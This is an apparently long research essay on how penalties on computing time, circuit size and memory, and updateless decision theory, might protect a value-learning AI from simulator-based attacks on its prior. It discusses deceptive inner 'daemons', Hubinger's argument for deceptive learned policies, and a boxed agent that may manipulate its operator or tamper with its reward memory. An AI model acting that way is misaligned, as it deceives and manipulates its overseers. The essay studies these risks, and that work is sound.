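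A local imitation might be a short, general learning program that picks up a person's habits from the data instead of containing them from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W takes 2^400 steps and the learner takes 2^40. Under S_Kt, the learner starts with more weight than W if its code is shorter than 760 bits. It then loses one bit of this advantage each time it assigns probability 1/2 to an outcome that W predicts with certainty. If physics is deterministic, these losses add up and W eventually has more weight. But if much of what the person types depends on random events, W has to encode those events too, and the learner may keep its advantage indefinitely.

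This would be harmless for an AI that only makes predictions. For an AI with a value pointer, it means the leading hypothesis contains no physical human. "The person at this terminal" could refer at most to the part of the program that generates plausible keystrokes, and nothing in the selection process makes that part respond as the real person would in situations that never came up. Asking it what the person would want after centuries of reflection might produce nonsense. The designers could tell the AI to ignore hypotheses in which the pointer has no referent and compare only the rest. The odds between W and S would then be the same as before, with the speed penalty still counting against S. This works only if the AI can distinguish a model that contains a person from one that only imitates a person's output, and if W keeps enough weight not to be lost in approximation.

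Speed priors also imply some strange beliefs about physics, two of which Schmidhuber embraced as predictions. The first is that apparently random events such as radioactive decay must follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program generates. The second is that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^−n. An AI that accepted the second would think the world had less than one chance in a thousand of lasting 1,024 times its present age, and would discount plans for the far future accordingly.

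*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) shows a related bias. It calculates the chance of still finding a shorter description of an object after some time without finding one. If the object comes from a speed prior, that chance is approximately zero, making the speed prior the most conservative of those compared. An AI with a speed prior has little reason to expect an explanation like real physics, which is compact but takes a great deal of computation.

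The choice of computer also matters more under a speed prior than under the universal prior. Under the universal prior, switching machines changes a program's length by a fixed number of bits. Under a speed prior, it can also change the running time, and a commenter on Cohen's proposal asked whether a quantum world calls for a quantum machine. Nobody knows a general way to simulate quantum systems quickly on an ordinary computer, and the obvious methods take exponentially more steps as the number of particles increases. With these methods, the logarithmic time penalty grows in proportion to the number of particles, so an exact W could lose more bits than there are atoms on Earth. Attackers in a world with simpler physics would avoid nearly all of this penalty if they faked the results of quantum experiments well enough that the AI's instruments couldn't detect the difference.

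## Penalties on circuit size and memory

Logarithmic time penalties are mild because programs can contain loops. An instruction to do something a trillion times is only a few dozen bits longer than an instruction to do it once, and Levin complexity adds about 40 bits for the trillion steps. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each combine two signals into one. It has no loops, so each gate acts only once as the signals travel from input to output. A circuit that reproduces a trillion-step loop step by step therefore needs at least a trillion gates. A circuit-size prior reduces a hypothesis's weight for every gate, so a hypothesis that simulates the attackers' universe would lose weight for each step of the simulation.

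### The price of each step

Suppose each gate halves a hypothesis's weight, a penalty of one bit. A working prior would have to penalize each gate more, because a gate's description must specify which earlier gates feed into it, but one bit per gate is enough to show the scale. The table compares this penalty with the time penalty in Levin complexity, using invented step counts and assuming one gate per step.

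| What the hypothesis computes | Steps | Time charge in Levin complexity | Charge at one bit per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person typing for an hour | 10^18 | about 60 bits | 10^18 bits |
| The same person reflecting for 1,000 years | 10^25 | about 83 bits | 10^25 bits |
| A universe where a civilization evolves and simulates the person | 10^40 | about 133 bits | 10^40 bits |

Under Levin complexity, the civilization's penalty is only 73 bits larger than the person's, and a short enough program could make up the difference. The difference grows to about 10^40 bits under the circuit-size prior. S's 20-bit lead in the running example would offset only 20 gates, and the 40 bits that a trillion zoo planets gain by being numerous would offset only 40. In 2011, Christiano worried about specifications of a person that go through a far more powerful agent simulating that person. Such specifications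 need too many gates to have a chance under this prior. The compact reasoner, which escaped most of the speed penalty, also does badly. If it needs even 1% more gates than the smallest model of the person, it loses 10^16 bits.

W also loses here, as it does under a very heavy speed penalty, and a local model of the person and the room takes the lead. The question is then whether the smallest local model could itself contain something hostile. In the exchange with Cohen about reasoners that derive fast approximations of physics, Christiano gave circuit size as an example of a penalty that might be steep enough to stop attackers, but he considered it an open question whether it would avoid every problem of this kind.

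### Networks that reuse their weights

Neural networks can resemble either circuits or programs. If every connection in a network has its own weight (a number that training adjusts), training must set a separate weight correctly for each step of the computation. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor reports Christiano's view that such networks are probably benign, and compares the effect to a severe penalty on extra computation.

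Most networks share weights. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Taylor notes that a sufficiently large convolutional network could run the Game of Life, which applies a single rule to every cell, and so would have the same problem as the universal prior. If updating one cell takes 20 weights, running a million cells for a thousand steps takes 20 billion weights without sharing and 20 with full sharing.

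The transformers behind current language models also share weights, since they apply the same ones at every position in a text. Christiano thought the question about circuits mattered little in itself because nearly all realistic learning methods have a strong bias toward simplicity, and weight sharing is one source of it. Weight sharing doesn't make an attack on such a network likely, because a fixed number of layers limits how long the network can compute on each pass, and simulating a universe with a civilization in it would take longer. But the argument that every step of computation adds to the penalty no longer applies, and Taylor suggested looking for a version of it that holds under weight sharing.

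### Whether the smallest circuit can be hostile

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behavior to a given accuracy, could be a "daemon". A daemon is an agent that predicts well only because this serves its own goals, and it may stop when circumstances change. Someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past may find one. Christiano suspected that selecting purely for efficiency, unlike using the universal prior, would avoid this problem.

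One argument holds that the smallest circuit that solves a prediction problem can't contain a daemon. If a circuit contains an agent that works out whether it should predict well and concludes that it should, some part of that agent does the predicting. That part alone would be a smaller circuit that solves the problem, and it would contain nothing that might later reach a different conclusion.

This is difficult to prove. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and its scheming may be hard to separate from its predicting. In the extreme case, the daemon is cryptographically scrambled, and no efficient procedure can turn its circuit into a smaller one that still works. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the most natural proof, which would show how to build it, wouldn't work. A commenter suggested that it might be enough to prove the claim for unscrambled circuits, if every scrambled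 circuit has an unscrambled equivalent that is no larger.

Other commenters offered counterexamples. One imagined a circuit that must predict what Christiano would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to some maximum. The obvious design chains together copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector that picks the nth result. A circuit that drops the selector and always reads the last result uses fewer gates. It still predicts correctly in training if, on any input that could be a training input, the simulated Christiano decides not to change his answer during the extra steps. Those steps give him thinking time that the task doesn't require. Another commenter imagined a circuit that must predict an opponent in a series of games. If the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games and plans to change tactics when they do, an accurate predictor contains both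 the opponent and the plan.

In both cases, the circuit contains an agent because the task is to predict one. An AI with a value pointer has the same task, since it must model a person who has goals and can plan. The two cases are therefore relevant to it, even though defenders of small circuits can reply that whoever set the task asked for an agent.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, gave a more general argument. If a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labeled examples" is large and varied enough, the smallest circuit that does well on average may be one that learns, by searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it. The set can be combined into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the set,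 so the same circuit is the smallest that reaches the required score. If its search finds a deceptive policy for at least one of the original tasks, the smallest circuit for the combined task is sometimes deceptive.

Hubinger's argument relies on the fact that a fast search need not find fast policies. Selecting for small size removes waste from the circuit that searches, but not from the policies it finds. The circuit may even be searching as well as it can for a policy that works. Hubinger left open whether some training objective could make the circuit search only for small circuits in turn. A later write-up under his supervision suggested that training might do this automatically if the penalty on computing time also applies to the learner inside the model.

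A commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any property. It shows that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to a question about single tasks. The argument then depends on whether the smallest circuit for a natural set of tasks would really learn. Another commenter doubted that it would. People use machine learning because they can't write the solution down, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody could find, so it could have the best policy for each task built in. Hubinger replied that building in policies requires a larger circuit with each added task, whereas a learning algorithm can be reused. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. It is hard to imagine a stored list of answers doing better than gradient descent, the standard method of moving downhill in steps.

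Circuits favor this reply because a circuit's size includes the whole of any table it stores, whereas a program can store a huge table and read a single entry. If the search is brute force, however, a circuit that performs it may be about as large as one that stores all the answers, because both grow exponentially with input size. Hubinger's premise is therefore most plausible for tasks with an efficient learning method. Predicting a person over many years could be one of them, since people learn. A circuit that predicts what someone will say after a decade of study must either reproduce the learning or store its results.

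Even a proof that the smallest circuit is safe would be of limited use, because nobody knows how to find that circuit. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem is the task of computing the size of a function's smallest circuit from the function's full table of outputs. According to *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021), whether this problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) is closely related to many long-standing open questions in complexity theory. A practical search would stop above the minimum. If the smallest model of the person has 10^18 gates, a search that gets within 1% of that size leaves up to 10^16 spare gates, which could be enough for a hostile reasoner.

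### The boxed agent's memory penalty

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) point out in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that the theory of short programs with limited memory has close ties to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. But a computer can reuse memory, so a universe that runs for a trillion years may need no more memory than one that runs for a year. A memory penalty therefore depends on how much of a world the program must keep track of at once, not on how long the world lasts.

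*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) contains the safety theorem that relies on such a penalty. It is the published version of the boxed agent proposal on which Cohen had invited objections. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies along with a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero. The agent acts to maximize reward in the current episode only, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

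The agent must learn that this is its situation, but its observations may also fit another interpretation. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. The second belief gives it a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models predict every observation equally well. W and S differ in the same way, so the remedy is relevant here.

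Cohen's first version of the remedy penalized computing steps and description length. After Christiano raised an objection about precomputed tables, a May 2019 revision replaced description length with the number of internal states in the machine that runs the model. The published version penalizes memory instead. It also drops two assumptions and an "amnesia antechamber" that the earlier setup required.

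In the published design, a world model has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during one, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between zero and one. At β = 1/2, each additional cell halves the weight, a penalty of one bit. An accurate model can stop simulating the outside world during an episode, while the door is closed, and catch up afterwards, when its memory is unlimited. But a model whose rewards depend on how the outside world responds to the agent's actions during the episode has to simulate that world during the episode, which should take more cells.

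Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They assume that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model needs (the Space Requirements Assumption), and that the agent gives the true environment some weight from the start. Given these assumptions, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent's leading model is benign in every episode after some point approaches one. They prove separately that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes to help it explore.

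They checked agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a proof of concept, and it supports only the general claim that modeling a larger system takes more memory.

The guarantee doesn't specify when the safe period begins. Commenting on an earlier version, Christiano argued that such a theorem needs no special machinery, because any model that keeps making different predictions from the true one will eventually lose. Cohen replied that the agent never tests its predictions about actions it doesn't take, and that he wanted a result that didn't depend on trying dangerous actions first. Christiano still thought the theorem established less than Cohen was aiming for. The theorem doesn't protect the operator either. Wei Dai objected to calling the whole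 agent "benign" when it would manipulate the operator's mind if this increased its reward. Cohen accepted that there was no guarantee about the operator and later called the agent "unambitious" instead. A designer who wanted to learn the operator's values from such an agent's records would need that guarantee.

The memory penalty would also do little against simulators. A program for S can run the attackers' universe between episodes, when the penalty doesn't count memory use. During an episode, it needs to simulate only the room and a fake operator, who takes up about as much memory as a real one. This is less of a problem for the boxed agent than it would be for an AI with a value pointer, because the boxed agent's design doesn't require it to work out what the operator ultimately values.

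### The cost to extrapolation

An AI that must work out what a person would want after 1,000 years of reflection needs a computation much like the attackers'. In both cases, simulated people think for a very long time and reach a conclusion that the AI acts on, so a penalty on circuit size doesn't distinguish the people the designers want to consult from those they want to exclude.

In the table, the reflection takes 10^25 gates. A size limit that allows it also allows any attackers whose universe takes fewer gates to simulate. If the attackers live in a small, simple world and simulate a single room using 10^24 gates, no size limit can exclude them and still admit the reflection. Levin complexity penalizes long computations less, since 1,000 years of reflection adds only 23 bits more than an hour of typing, but it therefore penalizes attackers less too.

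The argument for small circuits, if correct, raises another problem, because the process that removes a daemon's motives would also remove many of the person's. According to the argument, the smallest circuit omits any deliberation that doesn't affect its outputs in training. Most of a person's values don't affect what they type in an hour. If someone would type the same words whether or not they would eventually come to care about insects, the smallest circuit doesn't need to include that difference.

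### Charging only for the model of the person

The natural fix is to apply the penalty only while the AI looks for the person. The AI finds the least-penalized hypothesis that fits its observations, extracts the model of the person from it, and runs that model for as long as necessary. A commenter on Cohen's proposal asked why anyone with a good model of physics wouldn't use the resulting simulation of the human this way, since that seemed safer and more useful than the boxed agent. Cohen answered that his agent would be far more competitive, because it could do well with rough models long before it could simulate a human perfectly.

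Written out, the value of an action a is, up to a constant factor,

V(a) = the sum of 2^(−g(h)) · U(a; h, T) over all hypotheses h that fit the observations

where g(h) is the number of gates in h, and U(a; h, T) is how good the action is by the values that the person in h would hold after T years. The weight doesn't depend on T, so 1,000 years of reflection are free. The attackers' universe would still have to be part of h, where every gate counts.

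This removes the direct conflict, but the model must now remain faithful far beyond anything the AI has observed. Suppose, with another invented number, that each simulated hour has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the person's values in a way that would not happen to the real person. Over 1,000 years, or about 8.8 million hours, the chance of avoiding corruption is then about 1 in 6,400. A larger model might be more faithful, but the penalty favors the smallest one that reproduces the typing.

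To get better models without weakening the penalty, someone in the discussion of the boxed agent proposed making the penalty very severe, forbidding models that use less than a minimum amount of computation, and raising that minimum until the agent performs at a human level. If hostile models always need at least some constant factor more computation than harmless ones, there should be a range of minimums at which the agent is both capable and safe. This method could be adapted to predicting keystrokes, where the designers can measure success. But they have no such test for whether the model would reflect as the person would, so they would not know when to stop raising the minimum.

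The free stage also gives anything hostile in the model more time to develop. A small tendency to scheme might take up a few thousand gates and do nothing during the hour that the AI spends fitting the model, but it could develop into a plan over 1,000 simulated years. The counterexample with the simulated Christiano is a small version of this, since he too gets extra steps that the selection process didn't cover. As Hubinger argues, a penalty on the model also doesn't automatically extend to what the model produces when it runs.

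Attempts to leave one part of a hypothesis unpenalized have failed before. In the lookup-table exchange, the computation moved into the stage that wrote the table. Another researcher tried exempting bridge rules from the penalty and encountered the problem of "giant" universes, which perform every computation anyone might want, so the bridge rule only has to select one. If extrapolation is exempt, the designers have to set the extrapolation procedure themselves and prevent hypotheses from influencing it. Otherwise, a hypothesis that can mark some part of itself as "the person" could mark something that becomes a large and hostile computation when run.

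One way to limit both drift and scheming is to divide the reflection among many short-lived copies of the person. Each copy thinks for an hour, within the range in which the AI has tested the model, and delegates parts of the question to other copies. Christiano's version of this idea is called HCH. Its supporters hope that many short thinkers can together do the work of one person who thinks for a very long time, but this is uncertain. One participant in a discussion of HCH pointed out that the result isn't automatically aligned with the original person, and that the same would be true of a real human who lived for 10,000 years.

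## Updateless decision procedures: acting as if outside the simulation

Penalties on time, circuit size and memory are all meant to make S less probable. Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead changes how the AI acts on its probabilities. An AI that follows UDT chooses a whole policy by its expected value under the prior, without asking which copy of itself it is. The copy in the ordinary world and the copy in the attacker's simulation have seen the same things, so any policy makes them act alike. If far more depends on what the copy in the ordinary world does, the best policy is to act as though outside the simulation, even if the AI is almost certainly inside it.

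### Choosing a policy first

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) treats a world as a program that calls the AI's decision algorithm as a subroutine. The input X is everything the AI remembers and senses, and the output is what it does. Given X, the algorithm looks for every place where the programs its preferences cover call it with that input. It then estimates how each program would run for each possible output and returns the output with the best results. It never explicitly updates its probabilities. A program that never supplies X doesn't affect the choice, because it runs the same way whichever output the algorithm returns for X.

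Wei Dai later found a game that this procedure can lose. Two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Both copies reason identically, so both may choose A. The corrected procedure chooses a complete set of responses, such as "A for copy 1, B for copy 2", and each copy then looks up its own. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. The expected value of a policy f is

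EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) · U(E) over all possible histories E

where E covers every world the AI cares about, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the AI follows f, and U(E) is how good it is. The AI finds the policy with the highest value and does whatever that policy prescribes for X.

The counterfactual mugging puzzle, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, shows how an updateless procedure differs from one that updates first. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. On tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. In Wei Dai's version, the AI starts with $100. An AI that sees heads and updates on it will refuse, since paying now costs $100 and gains nothing. But averaged over both outcomes, a policy of paying is worth $5,050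 and refusing is worth $100. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that agents using the two most common decision theories refuse Omega but would have agreed if asked beforehand. An AI built on either theory therefore has an incentive to modify itself.

Whether paying is rational is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay about a close relative of UDT, describes the orthodox view of a similar puzzle, which is that people who turn down a guaranteed $1,000 are irrational even though most of them end up with a million. A designer can largely ignore this dispute, because she is choosing which AI to build and wants a good outcome.

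### A million to one, with known values

Suppose the AI already knows what humans value and S is a million times as probable as W. In W, the AI controls 10^50 units of value, because the future of many galaxies depends on its decision. In S, it controls only the 10^3 units that the attackers have set aside for their simulation. (All these numbers are invented.) If W has a weight of 1 and S has a weight of 10^6, then W contributes 10^50 to the expected value and S contributes 10^6 × 10^3, or 10^9, so the AI should act as though it were in W.

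The stakes differ by a factor of 10^47, or about 156 bits. After subtracting S's 20-bit lead, W still has a margin of 136 bits, and a trillion zoo planets would use up only 40 of them. This margin is larger than most of the speed penalties provided, and it doesn't make W any harder to believe. It could still be too small, because S's real lead could be much larger than 20 bits.

This result doesn't require UDT. In the 2016 discussion of Christiano's argument, the commenter who invented the muman observed that an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would also favor W, as long as much less utility depends on its actions in a simulation. After updating, such an AI gives W a probability of about one in a million, so W contributes about 10^44 and S about 10^3. W and S predict the observations equally well, so updating divides both contributions by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.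 UDT gives a different answer only if the AI's policy affects what the simulators do, or if somebody in one world cares what the AI does in another.

UDT may also change the starting odds. Wei Dai's procedure gives weights to whole worlds and finds the AI's copies by searching inside them, so a hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule. In the running example, W needs 150 bits for physics and S needs 170 for the attackers' universe, so without the bridge rules W would lead by 20 bits instead of trailing by 20. But the AI would have to recognize its own algorithm in the workings of a universe, a task Wei Dai leaves to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". And if the zoo planets are in our own universe, they belong to the same program as the real Earth, so the AI can distinguish them only by their stakes.

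Matolcsi applies the stakes argument to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance he is in a short-lived simulation and will soon see a message in the sky thanking him for his work, but he would turn down a friend's offer to bet $100 on it. Money is worthless to him if the simulation is about to end, and it is worth most in the unlikely case that he is in the ordinary world.

The argument requires that value keep growing with resources. Matolcsi makes it for utilitarians who care about scale, and admits that he has no good answer for selfish people. Suppose the people the AI serves mostly want long, comfortable lives for themselves and their families, and such lives are worth 10^10 units in W. W then contributes 10^10 against S's 10^9, and four more bits in S's favor would reverse the decision.

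Simulations can also have high stakes, for example if the simulators give the simulated people rewards in the outer universe. Matolcsi doesn't think this changes much, because decisions made in that outer universe matter even more, and ordinary worlds taken together are far larger than simulated ones. This is reassuring about accidental simulations, but an attacker can choose how much depends on the AI.

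### When the AI has to learn the values

With a value pointer, the AI must infer the U in McAllister's formula by studying the person at the terminal. If S is the leading explanation of what the AI sees, it may infer the attacker's values instead.

One participant in the 2016 discussion didn't see why this was a problem, because Mu can tamper with value learning only in the AIs it simulates. If every copy behaves as if it is outside the simulation, the simulated copies will learn corrupted values, but the copies in the ordinary world will study real humans and learn the right ones. Mu would have no influence on an AI that refused to consider it.

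This would work if the AI could observe a person's values directly. But it sees keystrokes and has to infer the values behind them, and the inference depends on which hypotheses it considers. The copy in the ordinary world must exclude the simulation hypotheses to behave as if it were outside the simulation, so the designers need a rule for identifying those hypotheses, which nobody has specified. The person who raised the question accepted this, saying they hadn't realized the rule would need a formal definition.

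A definition is difficult because a hypothesis is a program, and nothing in the program is labeled "simulation". A rule against computers that imitate Earth would miss the zoo planets, which are physical. A rule against worlds where somebody arranges the AI's observations to influence it would exclude the zoo planets, but it would also exclude W, because training fits the same description. The rule would have to distinguish the influence of the AI's real makers from everyone else's, which is what the pointer was supposed to do.

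The pointer problem can easily get into the decision theory itself, as a comment under Wei Dai's original post shows. The commenter wanted an algorithm that needed no special exceptions and suggested "do what my creator would want me to do". The AI would work out which response its creator would have chosen for each possible input, given unlimited time and computing power, and then give that response. Another participant called this "pass the buck" decision theory. It solves counterfactual mugging, since a creator would want the AI to pay. But "my creator" is indexical, so in S it refers to the attacker.

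UDT also creates a problem if the AI's policy can affect which values it ends up with. In an early discussion about defining an AI's goals as whatever a simulated human would decide on, one participant worried that the AI would choose a policy that made the human settle on goals that are easy to satisfy. Another replied that the human's simulation should take no input and never model the AI, so that the AI couldn't influence it. Designers can isolate a human they simulate themselves in this way, but not an attacker, who simulates the AI to find out what it will do.

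### Putting two agents' values on one scale

An AI that can't exclude S could still weigh both hypotheses, scoring W by human values and S by the attacker's, but it would need a rule for scaling the two utility functions. Without one, it couldn't tell whether the stakes still favor W. The figures of 10^50 and 10^3 were in the same units because human values applied in both worlds, whereas two agents' utility functions have no common unit. Multiplying all of the attacker's utilities by a trillion wouldn't change the attacker's preferences, but it would make S count a trillion times as much in the AI's sum.

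The stakes advantage disappears if the AI gives each agent's values the same range, with 0 for the worst outcome it could cause in that agent's world and 1 for the best. This rule sounds fair, but it treats control over a small simulation as equal to control over many galaxies. As a result, W contributes at most 1 and S at most 10^6, so S wins by a factor of a million.

The result changes if 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best possible histories of the whole world. Suppose the attackers' universe also contains 10^50 units of what they value, of which the AI can affect 10^3. The AI then controls the full range in W but only 10^−47 of it in S. After weighting, S contributes 10^−41, and W easily outweighs it. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) finds a similar sensitivity in a proposal for giving distant AIs some influence over ours. Suppose the influence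 they can earn depends on the fraction of all large regions of space in which they take some action. If only one region in 10^200 contains such an AI, their influence is practically zero. If it depends instead on the fraction of AIs that take the action, it can be substantial.

Even the whole-world scale fails, because the attacker's values must cover W. The attacker runs the simulation to change what happens there. In Wei Dai's framework, an agent in one world can have preferences about another, because the utility function can apply to the histories of several worlds together. The AI's choice in response to X determines what its copies do in both worlds. UDT therefore counts W's 10^50 units twice, once by human values with a weight of 1 and once by the attacker's values with a weight of 10^6.

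| How the AI scores its options | W contributes | S contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Human values, known in advance, apply in both worlds | 10^50 | 10^9 |
| Each agent's values, scaled to what the AI can affect | 1 | 10^6 |
| Each agent's values, scaled to that agent's whole world | 1 | 10^−41 |
| The attacker's values also count what happens in W | 10^50 | 10^56 |

(Each row has its own units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

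In the last row, UDT helps the attacker. An AI that counted only the effects it causes from where it is would find 10^3 units at stake in S and, given a scale that reflects resources, would still favor W. Because the updateless AI also considers what its copies do elsewhere, it gives an attacker in one universe a claim on resources in another.

An obvious repair is a rule that each agent's values judge only what happens in that agent's own world, but this ignores what people legitimately care about elsewhere, and attackers can get around it. They can make a large part of their own universe depend on the simulated AI's output, for instance by committing to burn 10^50 units of their own resources unless it hands over control. An AI that serves them in S must prevent this, so S's stake is again as large as W's, and S's weight determines what the AI does. If the AI complies, the attackers never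 have to burn anything. PreDCA, a proposal for identifying an AI's makers, also needs a rule of this kind to combine the values of several candidates.

### Measuring importance in advance

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers an importance-weighted predictor, which would weight each place where the AI might be by how much of the universe its decisions there affect. A natural Earth, whose inhabitants may settle other galaxies, would count for much more than a single zoo planet. Because the designers fix the measure of importance beforehand, the AI doesn't have to learn anyone's values first.

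Suppose the measure is the volume of space that a planet's inhabitants could come to control. The natural Earth might control a volume containing 10^11 galaxies, while each of a trillion zoo planets might control only its own solar system, so the natural Earth would far outweigh the zoos. The aliens could then give each zoo control of an empty region as large as the space around one galaxy. They would give up almost nothing, and the zoos together would control ten times as much space as the natural Earth.

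Taylor describes this kind of exploit, in which aliens give zoo Earths access to a region that the measure wrongly treats as important. Other simple measures have similar weaknesses. If the measure is mass, attackers can offer a black hole, and if it is computing power, they can offer a computer that runs pointless loops. A good measure would have to identify which parts of the universe matter, such as which regions humans could live in, before the AI has learned anything. Taylor was pessimistic about finding such a measure and reports that Christiano was too.

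A commenter replied that an AI with the correct utility function needs no separate measure, because it will automatically care more about decisions with larger consequences. The commenter added that this leads back to the problem of learning the utility function.

Infinite universes make stakes even harder to measure, because comparing stakes then requires a way to weight infinitely many ordinary and simulated worlds. The universal prior can supply the weights by giving more weight to moments that are easier to describe. Matolcsi finds this bizarre. He quotes a friend who believes the theory and said that humanity benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because a conspicuous landmark makes everyone nearby easier to describe. With these weights, attackers who put their simulation next to a landmark would increase both its stakes and its probability.

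Time discounting can have the same effect. Bostrom warns that an AI that discounts value by a fixed percentage each year from a fixed date may become obsessed with unlikely scenarios in which it exists much earlier than it seems to, perhaps because it is in a simulation. At 1% per year, discounting would multiply the weight of a simulation in which the AI exists 11,000 years earlier than it seems to by more than 10^47, enough to cancel W's advantage in the worked example.

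### Threats from simulators

Even an AI that knows human values may face threats. In a discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked a skeptic to imagine becoming confident that he was in a simulation whose owners would send him and his family to hell unless he stabbed his family. If he did, his family would come back to life and they would all go to heaven. Someone who loved his family and believed this would have a reason to stab them. In the worked example, a threat to destroy 10^45 units of what humans value would outweigh everything in W once multiplied by S's weight of 10^6.

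Under UDT, an AI can deter threats with a policy of ignoring them, since simulators who want to influence it have no reason to threaten it if they can predict that threats won't work. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* said he would refuse to do what the simulators want because they will invade his prior only if he would act as though they had. In McAllister's formula, the policy f affects M(f, E), so a policy of ignoring threats makes histories that contain threats less probable. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer updates first, so it takes the threat as given and only tries to limit the damage.

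Other commenters thought this relied on the decision theory to correct the prior it depends on. The AI needs a model of its situation to reason about the simulators at all, and it gets that model from its prior. A malign hypothesis would seem to the AI like any other belief about the world, perhaps a sudden prediction that nearly every available action leads to disaster. The AI can't decide to disregard its beliefs on the grounds that simulators have manipulated them, since that is also one of its beliefs. The defender replied with a sketch in which the probability of being in the attacker's simulation drops to zero on the supposition that the AI doesn't take the simulation into account. The two sides couldn't agree on what that supposition meant, and the defender acknowledged that nobody has formalized the kind of decision theory it requires.

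The policy also fails against simulators who don't respond to it. Suppose one in a thousand would make the threat and carry it out whatever the AI's policy was. Ignoring threats then reduces S's weight from 10^6 to 10^3, so the threatened loss of 10^45 units has a weighted value of 10^48, or 1% of what is at stake in W. That is tolerable, but a threat a thousand times larger wouldn't be. None of this helps an AI whose pointer the attacker has already captured, because the AI would regard the attacker as the one it serves and would obey without being threatened.

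### Bargains and mistaken priors

An updateless AI may still accept offers from simulators. Suppose they promise to create 10^43 units of what humans value in their own universe if the AI gives them 1% of what it controls in W. That 1% is worth 10^48 units, while the promised benefit, weighted by 10^6, is worth 10^49. UDT recommends accepting, for the same reason that it recommends paying Omega. The AI is still serving human values and accepts because it judges the bargain to be good for them.

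Whether it really is good depends on the prior. Another commenter on the 2025 post argued that if the universal prior is correct, the simulators are offering a trade. But if that prior gives far too much weight to universes that are only a few bits simpler, simulators with a more sensible prior can use it to cheat the AI. If W and S deserved equal weight, the AI in the example would give up 10^48 units for 10^43. The commenter added that any prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude has this weakness, since some civilization probably lives in the worlds it overrates.

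In reply, another participant thought that causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only the effects an action causes, would limit the damage. A CDT agent makes no concessions to universes it doesn't believe it is in, and experience should correct its beliefs. The commenter answered that simulators can influence the agent through those beliefs. If they run so many simulations that 99.9% of the agent's copies are inside them, and they reward the copies that obey, a CDT agent will obey. It makes the same mistake as the updateless agent, but because it overestimates the probability that it is in a simulation, whereas the updateless agent overvalues the offer.

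The participant who had defended CDT raised two doubts about this. A trillion simulations don't necessarily get a trillion times the weight of one, and the AI will learn that it isn't in a simulation when the promised rewards don't arrive. Threats might stay credible for longer, because simulators have to carry them out only if the AI disobeys. The commenter replied that the AI might learn this too late if the simulators demanded something irreversible, such as handing over all power before the reward was due. For a value pointer, this seems the stronger point, since an attacker can schedule the promised reward for after a handover that the AI can't undo.

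### Bostrom's proposal to heed distant AIs

Bostrom proposes deliberately making an AI responsive to other AIs that might exist elsewhere. He calls this a Hail Mary and intends it as a fallback in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI human values. An AI that maximizes paperclips because its designers failed would waste everything humanity might have had. If it had a reason to please distant superintelligences, and a few of them cared about people like us, it might save some of what humanity would otherwise lose.

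In one version, the AI imagines that a message from it appears in front of an alien superintelligence, asking what program the alien would like it to run, and then follows the answer it expects. In another, which Bostrom develops at more length, the AI wants distant AIs to make "cookies", small objects such as a particular one-megabyte file. A cookie costs an alien AI almost nothing, and ours can't make cookies in faraway places itself, so it has a reason to trade influence for them. The AI's utility, when U₁ is positive, is

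U = U₁ · (1 + γ · U₂)

plus a tiny extra term that keeps the AI interested in cookies if U₁ is zero. U₁ is the goal that the designers tried to specify, U₂ is a number from 0 to 1 such as the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter.

Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximizer with 10^11 galaxies and γ = 0.1. He says it would trade up to 10^9 galaxies to persuade 1% of the alien AIs to make a cookie, but the formula gives about 10^8, because raising U₂ by 0.01 raises U by only 0.1%. Bostrom then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of the gains, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within this group. Humans would then get a thousand galaxies on his figure, or a hundred on the corrected one. Even a hundred would be a large gain, since humans would otherwise get nothing.

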